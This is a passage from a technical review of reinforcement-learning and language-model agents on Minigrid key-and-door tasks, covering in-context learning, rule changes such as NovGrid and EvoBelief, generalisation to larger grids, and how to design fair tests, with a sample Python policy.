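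The agent cannot detect the door until it has the key, which makes the first episode hard for any agent. Its best strategy is to follow a closed route through all 100 tiles. Half of the time, this route passes the key before the door, and the agent succeeds. Otherwise, the agent walks over the door without noticing it and runs out of time before it gets back. Once the agent knows where the key and door are, it needs about 13 steps to fetch the key and reach the door if the start, key and door lie on random tiles. That leaves about 87 steps to collect reward at the door.

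About 45% of tiles never hold the key in the 80 training combinations, so in roughly 70% of new combinations the key, the door or both are on a tile where they never appeared in training. Other experiments use the same task with a much easier split. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on 6,233 of the 6,561 combinations in a 9 × 9 room and tests on the other 328. Each key tile then appears in training with about 77 of the 81 door tiles, so an "unseen" combination is just a new pairing of familiar tiles.

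The retrieval-augmented decision transformer is a network that predicts the next action from recent events and a desired future reward, with a searchable memory attached. During a test it works like this:

1. The memory starts empty.
2. At each step, the system turns the agent's latest stretch of play into a list of numbers and finds the stored stretches most similar to it.
3. It ranks these by their similarity and by the total reward of the episode they came from.
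4. The network chooses an action based on the recent steps and the top-ranked stretches.
5. When the episode ends, the system stores it.

This agent needed only 50 recent steps in its immediate input, while the agents it was compared with had two whole episodes. It still scored higher than they did on unseen combinations in the 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 rooms. In a 40 × 20 room, a version that used a general language model to compare stretches of play did better than one that used a network trained on the task. Even in the simpler Dark-Room task, which hides only a goal, the agent came close to the best possible score at 10 × 10 but fell well short of it in the two larger rooms.

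### Copying actions or learning their value

One of the rivals was Algorithm Distillation, which trains a network on complete records of other agents learning a task from scratch. The network learns to predict the recorded learner's next action, and the hope is that it picks up the process of improvement along the way. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, work out what this network does in the ideal case. Write *x* for the history so far, *a* for an action and *M* for a task. The network then chooses *a* with probability

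P(*a* | *x*) = the sum over *M* of P(*M* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *M*).

The agent estimates how well each task fits the history, then acts as the recorded learner would have acted in that task. Finding a key rules out every combination with the key elsewhere. But the sum includes only training tasks, so if the agent finds a key where none of the 80 training combinations had one, even a perfect fit to the records doesn't determine how it should act. Any success there depends on how the network generalises beyond the training tasks, which the formula doesn't cover.

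Ma and colleagues' agent, which compresses older history into a few stored vectors, earned more reward than plain Algorithm Distillation in a 9 × 9 Dark Key-Door room. Two other methods beat both, but one learns from the optimal action for each situation and the other from desired returns, information a designer often doesn't have.

Schmied and colleagues were also concerned about all methods that learn by predicting recorded actions. Such training doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so the network can repeat its own mistakes. They suggested training it to estimate the value of actions instead, and later work supports this. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, compared the two approaches on more than 150 datasets. Learning from reward did about 30% better than Algorithm Distillation on average, and twice as well in XLand-MiniGrid,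 a family of grid worlds modelled on Minigrid. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, found the same advantage in most of their tests when the recorded play was poor. The main exception was Dark Key-Door with expert recordings. They attributed this to its very sparse rewards, which provide little information for estimating the value of actions.

### What improvement over episodes shows

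A score that rises over 40 episodes shows that the agent uses its memory. Lin and colleagues tested this directly in the version with a hidden goal and no key. Their agent averaged a reward of 14.46 after training on random play, but 0.38 when they trained it without access to the history, as one would expect, since no fixed route can do well when the goal keeps changing place.

A rising score doesn't show that the agent has learned how to learn. A short program that wanders at random, saves the actions of its best episode and repeats them from then on would also improve its score, as long as every episode begins on the same tile. Schmied and colleagues say they can't tell how far in-context agents learn from their history and how far they copy from it. They also saw no improvement from one episode to the next on unseen robot tasks or video games, where the agent can observe most of what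 it needs. Their design makes copying especially likely, because the ranking in step 3 favours stretches from the most rewarding episodes.

Two changes would improve the test. The experimenter can move the agent's starting tile after its first success, which usually stops a copied list of actions from working, as in level A. The experimenter can also count how many different tiles the agent visits before it first finds the key. Random wandering revisits the same tiles, so having few repeats shows that the agent has learned to search, which is the half of the task that copying can't explain.

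Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, come closer to separating these than earlier work does. Their agent, Recurrent Summary Memory, keeps up to 32 recent steps in full and rewrites a small summary of everything older each time that buffer fills. They trained it on 500-step tasks, each with repeated attempts at one 8 × 8 room, and tested it on 256 new rooms. Some test runs lasted 4,000 steps. In half of these the key and door stayed in place, and in the rest they moved every 500 steps while the agent kept its memory.

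Across the long tests, which also included a maze task, the agent kept up its performance to the end, while agents that stored ever more history got worse. It also recovered better than those agents after a change. In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced the agent's summary with one from a different task, and its behaviour shifted towards that task. Clearing the summary removed its benefit. So the agent acts on what the summary contains, and a longer run or a warmed-up network can't account for the improvement. When the key moves, an agent that can only accumulate facts will keep returning to the old tile, so recovery requires dropping a fact that is no longer true.

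### NovGrid: changing the rule after training

In Dark Key-Door the agent trains on rooms that differ, so it can learn to search. Adapting is harder when a rule that held throughout training stops holding. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents an add-on that switches a Minigrid environment to a second level generator at an episode the experimenter chooses. It comes with eleven ready-made changes. In one, the blue key opens the door instead of the yellow key. Others make a door require two keys, unlock a door that used to need a key, or make lava harmless. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a later account of the same environments, stresses that the agent can only discover a change by encountering it.

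Balloch and colleagues sort the changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. A "barrier" change makes it longer, a "shortcut" makes it shorter and a "delta" leaves it the same. Changing which key works is a delta, so the new task is no harder than the old one and any drop in performance must come from what the agent had learned.

They tried it with a PPO agent on a 6 × 6 grid with two keys and one door. The agent trained for 500,000 steps with one key working, then for another 500,000 with the other. A random agent never earned anything on this task. NovGrid has four measures:

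| Measure | Definition | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | score under the new rule before any further learning, minus a random agent's score | 0.053 |
| One-shot adaptive performance | score after one episode under the new rule | 0.22 |
| Adaptive efficiency | steps until the score settles | about 300,000 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | final score minus a random agent's score | 0.8 |

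The agent's performance collapsed almost completely at the switch. Recovery took more than half of the original training time, and performance stayed below its earlier level. This is likely because the agent hardly ever picks up the other key after 500,000 steps, so it has few chances to learn from doing so.

Resilience measures only the score after the change, so an agent that falls from 0.95 to 0.05 gets the same value as one that falls from 0.30 to 0.05. The score just before the switch should be reported alongside it. Resilience can also hide a missed shortcut. If the door no longer needs a key, an agent that keeps fetching one still solves every level and looks resilient without having adapted. Regret under the new rule would reveal this, because the best possible score has gone up.

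The one-shot figure is the least reliable of the four because it describes one agent after a single episode, and an agent that finds the right key by luck would also score well.

### EvoBelief: the matching key never works

A PPO agent expects yellow keys to work only if it learned this in training, whereas a language model has read about keys, locks and games before it ever sees a grid. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses Minigrid levels designed to make this prior knowledge misleading. Each level has two rooms separated by a locked door, three keys, and a box in the far room that the agent has to lift. The red key matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works for the first twenty episodes and the green key for the next twenty, and the agent is not told about the switch. Apart from three fixed layouts at the start, the objects and the agent move to new places in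 each episode, so memorising a route doesn't help.

There are three families of levels. They share the keys and the switch, and differ in what else is unusual:

- In MG-R, the working key unlocks and opens the door, and the agent can then lift the box.
- In MG-C, the box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty. After entering the far room, the agent has to close the door behind it and drop the key.
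- In MG-M, the working key only unlocks the door. The agent has to put the key down and toggle the door a second time to open it.

The agent reads the level as text and has 24 decisions per episode. One command can cover a whole stage, such as entering the far room, so finding a path isn't part of the difficulty, and a good episode can take as few as seven decisions.

EvoBelief is a system built around a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights stay fixed. It keeps a list of rules about the environment and revises them as follows:

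1. The language model proposes an action and predicts the result, without access to the list.
2. If the result contradicts the prediction, or if something unknown affects the next decision, the system forms a hypothesis: under condition *C*, action *A* leads to result *Y*.
3. It tests the hypothesis, either in the course of normal play or by spending some of its actions on an experiment.
4. A hypothesis becomes a rule only after it has held for different objects or places in at least two episodes.
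5. Rules can correct the model's predictions, and the system can chain several into a plan. Counterexamples narrow a rule or remove it.

Wang and colleagues compared this with two baselines. The frozen world model uses the same language model for proposals and predictions but has no learned rules. WorldEvolver is an earlier agent that stores past events and facts about the environment and updates them during play. Each figure is the percentage of episodes solved out of 60.

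| Family | Frozen world model: blue works | Green works | WorldEvolver: blue works | Green works | EvoBelief: blue works | Green works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MG-R | 48 | 50 | 20 | 27 | 83 | 78 |
| MG-C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 95 |
| MG-M | 2 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 78 | 82 |

Wang and colleagues used the MG-C and MG-M levels in this table while building the system. EvoBelief kept its advantage on new levels from those families, solving 70% of episodes while the frozen world model solved 1%.

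EvoBelief's scores in MG-C and MG-M are higher after the switch than before it. However, in the first twenty episodes the system also had to discover the odd rule about the box or the door, which stayed valid after the switch. One MG-C run shows more clearly how the switch hurt performance. Every plan up to episode 20 relied on the rule about the blue key, which failed immediately after the switch, in episodes 21 and 22. The system dropped that rule, succeeded again in episode 24 and confirmed a rule about the green key in episode 26. EvoBelief adapted far faster than the PPO agent in NovGrid, but the PPO agent had to control every move and started without any knowledge of keys.

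### Telling a colour habit from trial and error

In MG-R, the frozen world model solved about half of the episodes even though it expected the red key to work, because it could try the others when red failed. Wang and colleagues describe another simple agent without memory of earlier episodes. In its first MG-C episode, it picked up the red key, toggled the door three times, tried the remaining keys and opened the door on its fourteenth step. It then tried to lift the box three times with the door still open. Such an agent learns by trial within an episode, but it starts again with the red key in the next one.

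As in the levels with a matching key and a decoy, the first key the agent carries to the door is more informative than the success rate:

| Agent | Episode 1 | Episode 15 | Episode 21 | Episode 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only knows that colours match | red, then gives up | red, then gives up | red, then gives up | red, then gives up |
| Tries other keys, forgets between episodes | red | red | red | red |
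| Remembers what worked, never revises it | red | blue | blue | blue |
| Remembers and revises | red | blue | blue | green |

These agents are again idealised. Episodes 15 and 35 together identify the last agent. Episode 21 can't identify it, because an agent that revises its beliefs has no reason to do so until the blue key fails. MG-R is the best family for this count, since in the other two families an agent can choose the right key every time and still fail at the box or the door.

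The table also explains a pattern in MG-R. The frozen world model scored 48% before the switch and 50% after it, as expected of an agent with no memory that the switch could make outdated. EvoBelief's score fell five percentage points, but that is only three episodes out of 60 and could be chance.

Further experiments suggest that much of EvoBelief's success came from trial and error within an episode. Without active experiments, it solved 0.4% of episodes, no better than the frozen world model. Another variant formed and checked rules but never executed a planned step, so every action came from an experiment or from the language model's own proposal. This variant solved 57% of episodes, compared with 70% for the full system on the same levels, so acting on remembered rules added 13 percentage points.

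The Minigrid tests measure the whole system, in which ordinary program code derives the rules from recorded events, schedules the experiments and makes the plans. They give little evidence of how much the language model contributes, or of whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would revise its belief about the keys if it simply had notes from earlier episodes. A baseline with such notes would be useful. In a set of household tasks, Wang and colleagues gave every agent a memory of past events, and EvoBelief's lead over the frozen world model with the same language model fell from 24 points to 11. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, so the baselines' near-zero scores may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

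### What "unseen" means for a language model

Most other recent tests of language models in key-and-door grids give the model the rule. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) turns DoorKey into text that begins with the instruction to collect the matching key, unlock the door and enter the goal, and also lists what lies ahead and what the agent carries. In *ASK in the Dark* (2026), a language model helps a PPO agent in 8 × 8 DoorKey. The prompt explains when picking up and toggling work, and one field tracks whether the agent should now look for the key, the door or the goal. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a ten-tile corridor with the key always at the left end and the door always at the right.

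These choices make sense for research on planning or faster training, but a model that succeeds in these setups does so by following instructions or using a fixed arrangement, without having to find anything out. The same setups would test adaptation if the experimenter deleted the sentence about the matching key and changed which key works.

Even without such a sentence, the model may have learned the rule from its training data, since Minigrid's source code is public, as are tutorials, papers and solutions. An experimenter who trains a PPO agent from scratch can list every training level and check that no test level is among them, but outsiders can't do this for a language model. Generating test levels from a new seed helps little, because the training data may include the code that generates the levels, and the model can learn that a yellow key opens a yellow door without seeing any particular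 level.

Three kinds of prior exposure have different effects. A model that knows the rule doesn't have to discover it, but still has to find its way through a new level. A model that has read a general solution for DoorKey could follow it on any stock level, as a hand-written program would. Memorised answers to particular levels matter least, because larger grids have so many possible levels. If a model already knows the rule, its success on stock levels is no evidence that it learned by trial. Knowing the rule isn't cheating in any ordinary sense, since a person who sits down to the task knows it too.

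EvoBelief's red key deals with this because a model that has memorised Minigrid's documentation will choose the wrong key. This protection won't last, because the order of the keys and the timing of the switch are the same in every run. Both have been public since October 2026, so the next language model could be trained on them. Drawing them at random for each run would fix this. If any two of the three keys can be used, in either order, and the switch can happen at any episode from 10 to 30, there are 3 × 2 × 21 = 126 possible schedules. The red key would then work in some runs, and these would need a separate score because prior knowledge helps the agent in them.

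Wang and colleagues also swapped all the colour and room names in the text the agents read. EvoBelief solved 81% of episodes with the new names, compared with 70% with the old ones, and the frozen world model solved 7% instead of 1%. So EvoBelief doesn't depend on particular names such as "blue". But a consistent swap changes the colour names of the door and its matching key together, so the decoy is as misleading as before. The experiment therefore can't show how much the models rely on what they have read about matching colours.

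Invented words would be a better way to separate the effect of a model's reading from what it learns by trial. The text could call the three keys "dax", "wug" and "fep" and the door "blicket", with no mention of colours, while everything works as in stock DoorKey with two useless keys added. If a model solves the ordinary version at once and the disguised one only after several episodes, the difference in its first-episode performance measures what its reading contributed. Its improvement over later episodes of the disguised version measures what it learned by trial. Running both versions again with a changed lock would show whether the familiar names, which helped under the old rule, slow the model down under the new one.

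## Larger grids and more keys

An agent in a larger grid still has to fetch the matching key, open the door and reach the goal, whereas a changed lock requires it to discover a new rule. An agent that solves 8 × 8 levels perfectly can fail at 16 × 16 even if it hasn't memorised anything. Larger levels have longer routes and may contain more objects to tell apart, and their size also affects what the agent observes and how much time it gets.

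### Why a bigger level can defeat a good policy

Small faults cause more failures on longer routes. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of entering a loop it can't leave, it solves 82% of levels with a 20-step route and 67% of levels with a 40-step route, although it is equally reliable at every step.

The agent may also have to remember things for longer. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) describes a zero-shot test of this, in which PPO agents trained on 8 × 8 DoorKey played on a 16 × 16 grid. Some agents used an LSTM for memory, and others used GateL0RD, a memory designed to change only occasionally. The two did about equally well on the small grid, but the GateL0RD agents did better on the large one. The paper attributes this to GateL0RD retaining information for longer, which is plausible, but the larger grid also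 changed what the agents saw.

Stock DoorKey has only one key, so an agent trained on it can learn to pick up any key it finds. If a level has four keys and only one fits the door, this agent picks up the right one first about a quarter of the time.

The default view is 7 × 7 tiles on every grid, but what it contains depends on the grid's size. An 8 × 8 level has a 6 × 6 interior, so every view includes some wall or hidden area. In a 16 × 16 level, the agent can stand in the middle of a room and see only floor, which never happened in training. A memoryless agent that learned to steer by the walls might turn in circles there.

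If the agent sees the whole grid, moving from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 increases the number of inputs from 192 to 768. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) pads every grid to 25 × 25 so that the same network can work on different sizes. But if such a network is trained only on 8 × 8 grids, the inputs for the tile where the 16 × 16 goal lies have always contained padding. If the agent then walks to the wrong place in the larger grid, these untrained inputs may be the cause.

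Some size tests also change the layout. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on a single two-room maze and tested them on new mazes with two or four rooms. An ordinary agent averaged 0.17 across the tests. This average doesn't show how much the extra rooms mattered, because an agent trained on one maze may fail in any new one. Comparing scores on the new two-room mazes with scores on the four-room mazes would be more informative, although the four-room mazes also allowed larger rooms.

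### Carrying over rules

Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, varied size and keys separately. They trained PPO agents on DoorKey at 8 × 8 and 16 × 16, with one, two or four keys, and guided the training with three logical rules:

1. Pick up a key if it matches a door's colour and the agent is carrying nothing.
2. Toggle a locked door if the agent carries a key of the same colour.
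3. Go to the goal once the door is unlocked.

The rules contain no coordinates, so they apply to any grid size. People supplied the vocabulary, including "same colour" and "locked".

The published accounts disagree about where the rules come from. In their main text, Murari and colleagues describe deriving them from experience at 8 × 8 with one key, but in their appendix they credit Hazra and De Raedt's *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In an earlier study, *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Veronese, Farinelli and Meli say that Hazra and De Raedt learned the rules on a 5 × 5 grid with one key. Hazra and De Raedt, however, describe a room with keys of various colours. Their account seems more likely, because a learner would be unlikely to include a colour condition if the only key always matched the door. If so, the rules were learned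 on a problem that already involved choosing between keys.

Murari and colleagues tried two ways of using the rules in training. H-PPO-Product changes the probabilities from which the agent draws its next action. It multiplies the probability of each action that the rules favour by 1 + λ*ε*, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Here λ is the trust placed in the rules, and *ε* shrinks during training. Suppose the network gives "pick up" a 10% chance and the rules favour it. With λ = *ε* = 1, the chance becomes

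0.1 × 2 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2) = 18%.

When *ε* reaches 0, the chance is 10% again, unless the network has learned to raise it.

H-PPO-SymLoss changes the learning step instead. It builds a reference policy that gives weight *η* to favoured actions and 1 − *η* to the others. With five actions, one of them favoured, and *η* = 0.8, the favoured action has a reference probability of 50% and the others 12.5% each. PPO's training objective stops reinforcing an action once its probability has risen by 20%. H-PPO-SymLoss adds a term with the same limit, but measures the rise from the reference policy. When an action turns out better than expected, this term can raise its probability to 60% if the rules favour it, but only to 15% if they don't. The term's weight also falls to 0 during training. The term can do little until the agent has had some success, which fits Murari and colleagues' finding that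 H-PPO-SymLoss helps less with early exploration.

All methods learned quickly on 8 × 8 grids with one key. On 16 × 16 grids with four keys, only H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible score. Veronese and colleagues had used the same rules with Q-learning and left out the larger setting because every method did poorly there.

However, Murari and colleagues reused the rules but trained a new network for each of the six harder settings, for between 5 million and 100 million steps. They kept most of the learning settings tuned at 8 × 8 with one key. They didn't test any policy on a grid size or number of keys it hadn't trained on, and leave zero-shot generalisation to future work. The results are therefore evidence that the rules speed up learning, not that a policy learned on a small grid works on a large one.

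The choice of actions may also have increased the benefit of the rules. Murari and colleagues list five actions: the two turns, moving forward, picking up and toggling. Without a drop action, an agent that picks up the wrong key loses the episode. With four keys, an untrained agent that picks up whichever key it meets first would lose about three quarters of its episodes. Repeating the comparison with a drop action would show how much of the rules' advantage comes from not picking up the wrong key.

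Hazra and De Raedt did test trained policies on levels with additional keys and doors. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so these averages are shares of episodes solved:

| Policy | Training levels | More keys and doors |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Graph network | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Plain network | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The plain network did best in training and worst of the three trained policies in the test. A rule about "a key" applies to any number of keys, whereas a plain network has to learn what each input means. The result is good evidence about telling objects apart, but it doesn't test longer routes, because a single action in this experiment took the agent all the way to a key and picked it up.

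### Language models on both sides

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, carried over complete policies. A language model, GPT-5.2, wrote both the Minigrid levels and the policies as Python programs. The set-up is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The policy designer tries to raise the success rate, and the environment designer tries to lower it. Each of the environment designer's programs is a level generator that makes a different layout every episode. A round works like this:

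1. The policy designer writes several edited versions of an earlier policy. The system keeps the one that does best on the newest generator.
2. The system runs every stored policy on every stored generator, for 100 episodes each.
3. From these results, it calculates the mixture of policies with the highest success rate on its worst generator.
4. The environment designer writes several edited versions of the latest generator, and the system keeps the one on which the mixture does worst.

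The environment designer optimises for low success rather than high regret, so it could meet this objective by making impossible levels. A fixed set of search functions prevents this by checking that each level has a solution.

The mixture matters when the newest policy has lost an older skill. Suppose there are two policies and two generators:

| Policy | Success on generator 1 | Success on generator 2 | Worst |
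|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Newer | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Half of each | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best mixture (38% older, 62% newer) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The agent uses these weights to draw one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. With the best mixture, the environment designer does equally well with either generator. That mixture is the policy player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium.

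Sygkounas and colleagues then tested the policies on three standard Minigrid tasks that were not used in the contest. They ran the contest twice, with 100 test episodes per task each time.

| Task | Latest policy alone | Equal mixture of all policies | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom, six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| LockedRoom | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

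These scores on new tasks are perfect, but the latest policy did equally well alone, so they don't show that the calculated mixture helped. Sygkounas and colleagues also call the test tasks substantially simpler than the contest levels, which often needed several keys in the right order. The new DoorKey task at 16 × 16 was therefore not a harder version of what these policies had already solved.

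The programs also had an easier task than a standard Minigrid agent because they received the whole grid and their exact position. The instructions to GPT-5.2 explained the object codes and how keys and doors work, but this wasn't enough by itself. When Sygkounas and colleagues asked for a policy for the hardest levels without going through the easier ones first, GPT-5.2 consistently failed to write one that worked. The PPO agents they trained for comparison solved only 12% of episodes even in the starting environment, so that baseline was probably poorly tuned.

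### Reading a policy for memorised coordinates

A person can look for memorised positions in a written policy before running it. The program below plays DoorKey with a view of the whole grid. It chooses a target, searches for the shortest way to face it, and returns the first action:

```python
STEP = [(1, 0), (0, 1), (-1, 0), (0, -1)]   # right, down, left, up

def find(env, kind):
    for x in range(env.width):
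        for y in range(env.height):
            tile = env.grid.get(x, y)
            if tile and tile.type == kind:
                return x, y

def policy(env):
    act, door = env.actions, find(env, "door")
    if env.grid.get(*door).is_open:
        target, last = find(env, "goal"), act.forward
    elif env.carrying:
        target, last = door, act.toggle
    else:
        target, last = find(env, "key"), act.pickup

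    start = (*env.agent_pos, env.agent_dir)
    first, queue = {start: last}, [start]
    for x, y, d in queue:
        ahead = x + STEP[d][0], y + STEP[d][1]
        if ahead == target:
            return first[x, y, d]
        options = {act.left: (x, y, (d - 1) % 4),
                   act.right: (x, y, (d + 1) % 4)}
        tile = env.grid.get(*ahead)
        if tile is None or tile.can_overlap():
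            options[act.forward] = (*ahead, d)
        for action, state in options.items():
            if state not in first:
                first[state] = (action if (x, y, d) == start
                                else first[x, y, d])
                queue.append(state)
    return None
```

This program should solve every stock DoorKey level at any size. If `find(env, "goal")` is replaced with `(6, 6)`, the program solves every 8 × 8 level but no 16 × 16 level, and a reader can see why from that one line. If it is replaced with `(env.width - 2, env.height - 2)`, the program always heads for the bottom-right corner, which works on stock levels of every size. A reader can spot this shortcut in the code, although testing on different grid sizes would never expose it.

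The original program contains no memorised coordinates, but it fails when a level has a second key to the left of the correct one. `find` returns the leftmost key, so the agent carries the wrong key to the door and toggles for ever. Checking the key's colour would fix this.

The failure caused by a blocked door is harder to fix. If a ball is on the tile in front of the locked door, on the agent's side, the program collects the key, finds no free tile from which to face the door, and returns `None`. The level is still solvable, but because the agent can carry only one object, it has to put the key down, move the ball and go back for the key. The program has no step for moving a ball because its author assumed that the way to the door would be clear.

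COvolve's best Minigrid policy may have the same gap. According to Sygkounas and colleagues' summary, it plans over the agent's position and direction, the colour of the key it holds and which doors are open, then takes the first step of the plan and plans again. The summary doesn't mention moving balls out of the way. ObstructedMaze, where balls block some of the doors, would test whether the policy can do this. Sygkounas and colleagues show a picture of the full version among their unseen benchmarks but give no score for it. They also describe their final policies as too extensive to analyse line by line, so the code may not have been checked in full, even though it is readable in principle.

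### What a fair size test holds constant

DoorKey's default time limit is 10 × size², which gives 640 steps at 8 × 8 and 2,560 at 16 × 16. The limit quadruples, while routes only roughly double. Suppose the shortest route takes 20 steps in a small level and 40 in a large one, and an agent takes five times as long as necessary in both. It needs 100 and 200 steps, so relative to the shortest route it is equally good at both sizes. Its score at 8 × 8 is 1 − 0.9 × 100/640 = 0.86. At 16 × 16 its score depends on the limit:

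| Limit at 16 × 16 | How it compares with 8 × 8 | Score at 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | default formula | 0.93 |
| 640 | same number of steps | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | same multiple of the shortest route | 0.86 |

The default step limit makes the agent look better on the larger grid, while a fixed limit makes it look worse and can turn success into failure. For example, an agent that needs 700 steps in a large level scores 0.75 with the default limit but 0 with a limit of 640. The fairest limit is the same multiple of the shortest route's length at every grid size, with the success rate and the number of extra steps reported separately.

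If the agent trains at both sizes, the discount factor needs the same care, because it makes later rewards count for less. Murari and colleagues kept it at 0.99 throughout. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 200 steps away for 13%. With a factor of 0.995, the reward 200 steps away would count for 37%.

The rules, colours, actions and type of view should also stay the same, and grid size and the number of keys should change one at a time. The Farama Foundation's *Minigrid Environments* describes every environment as adjustable in size, so an experimenter can add 10 × 10 and 12 × 12 grids to see whether performance falls gradually or collapses at a particular size. A network trained directly at 16 × 16 is another useful control. If it also fails at that size, the small-grid agent's failure is only weak evidence about generalisation.

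Murari and colleagues' experiment already has most of what such a test needs. Their agents saw 7 × 7 tiles at both grid sizes, so each of the six trained networks could run unchanged in the other five settings. The network trained at 8 × 8 with one key could be tested at 16 × 16 with one key, to see whether it handles longer routes, and at 8 × 8 with four keys, to see whether it can tell keys apart.
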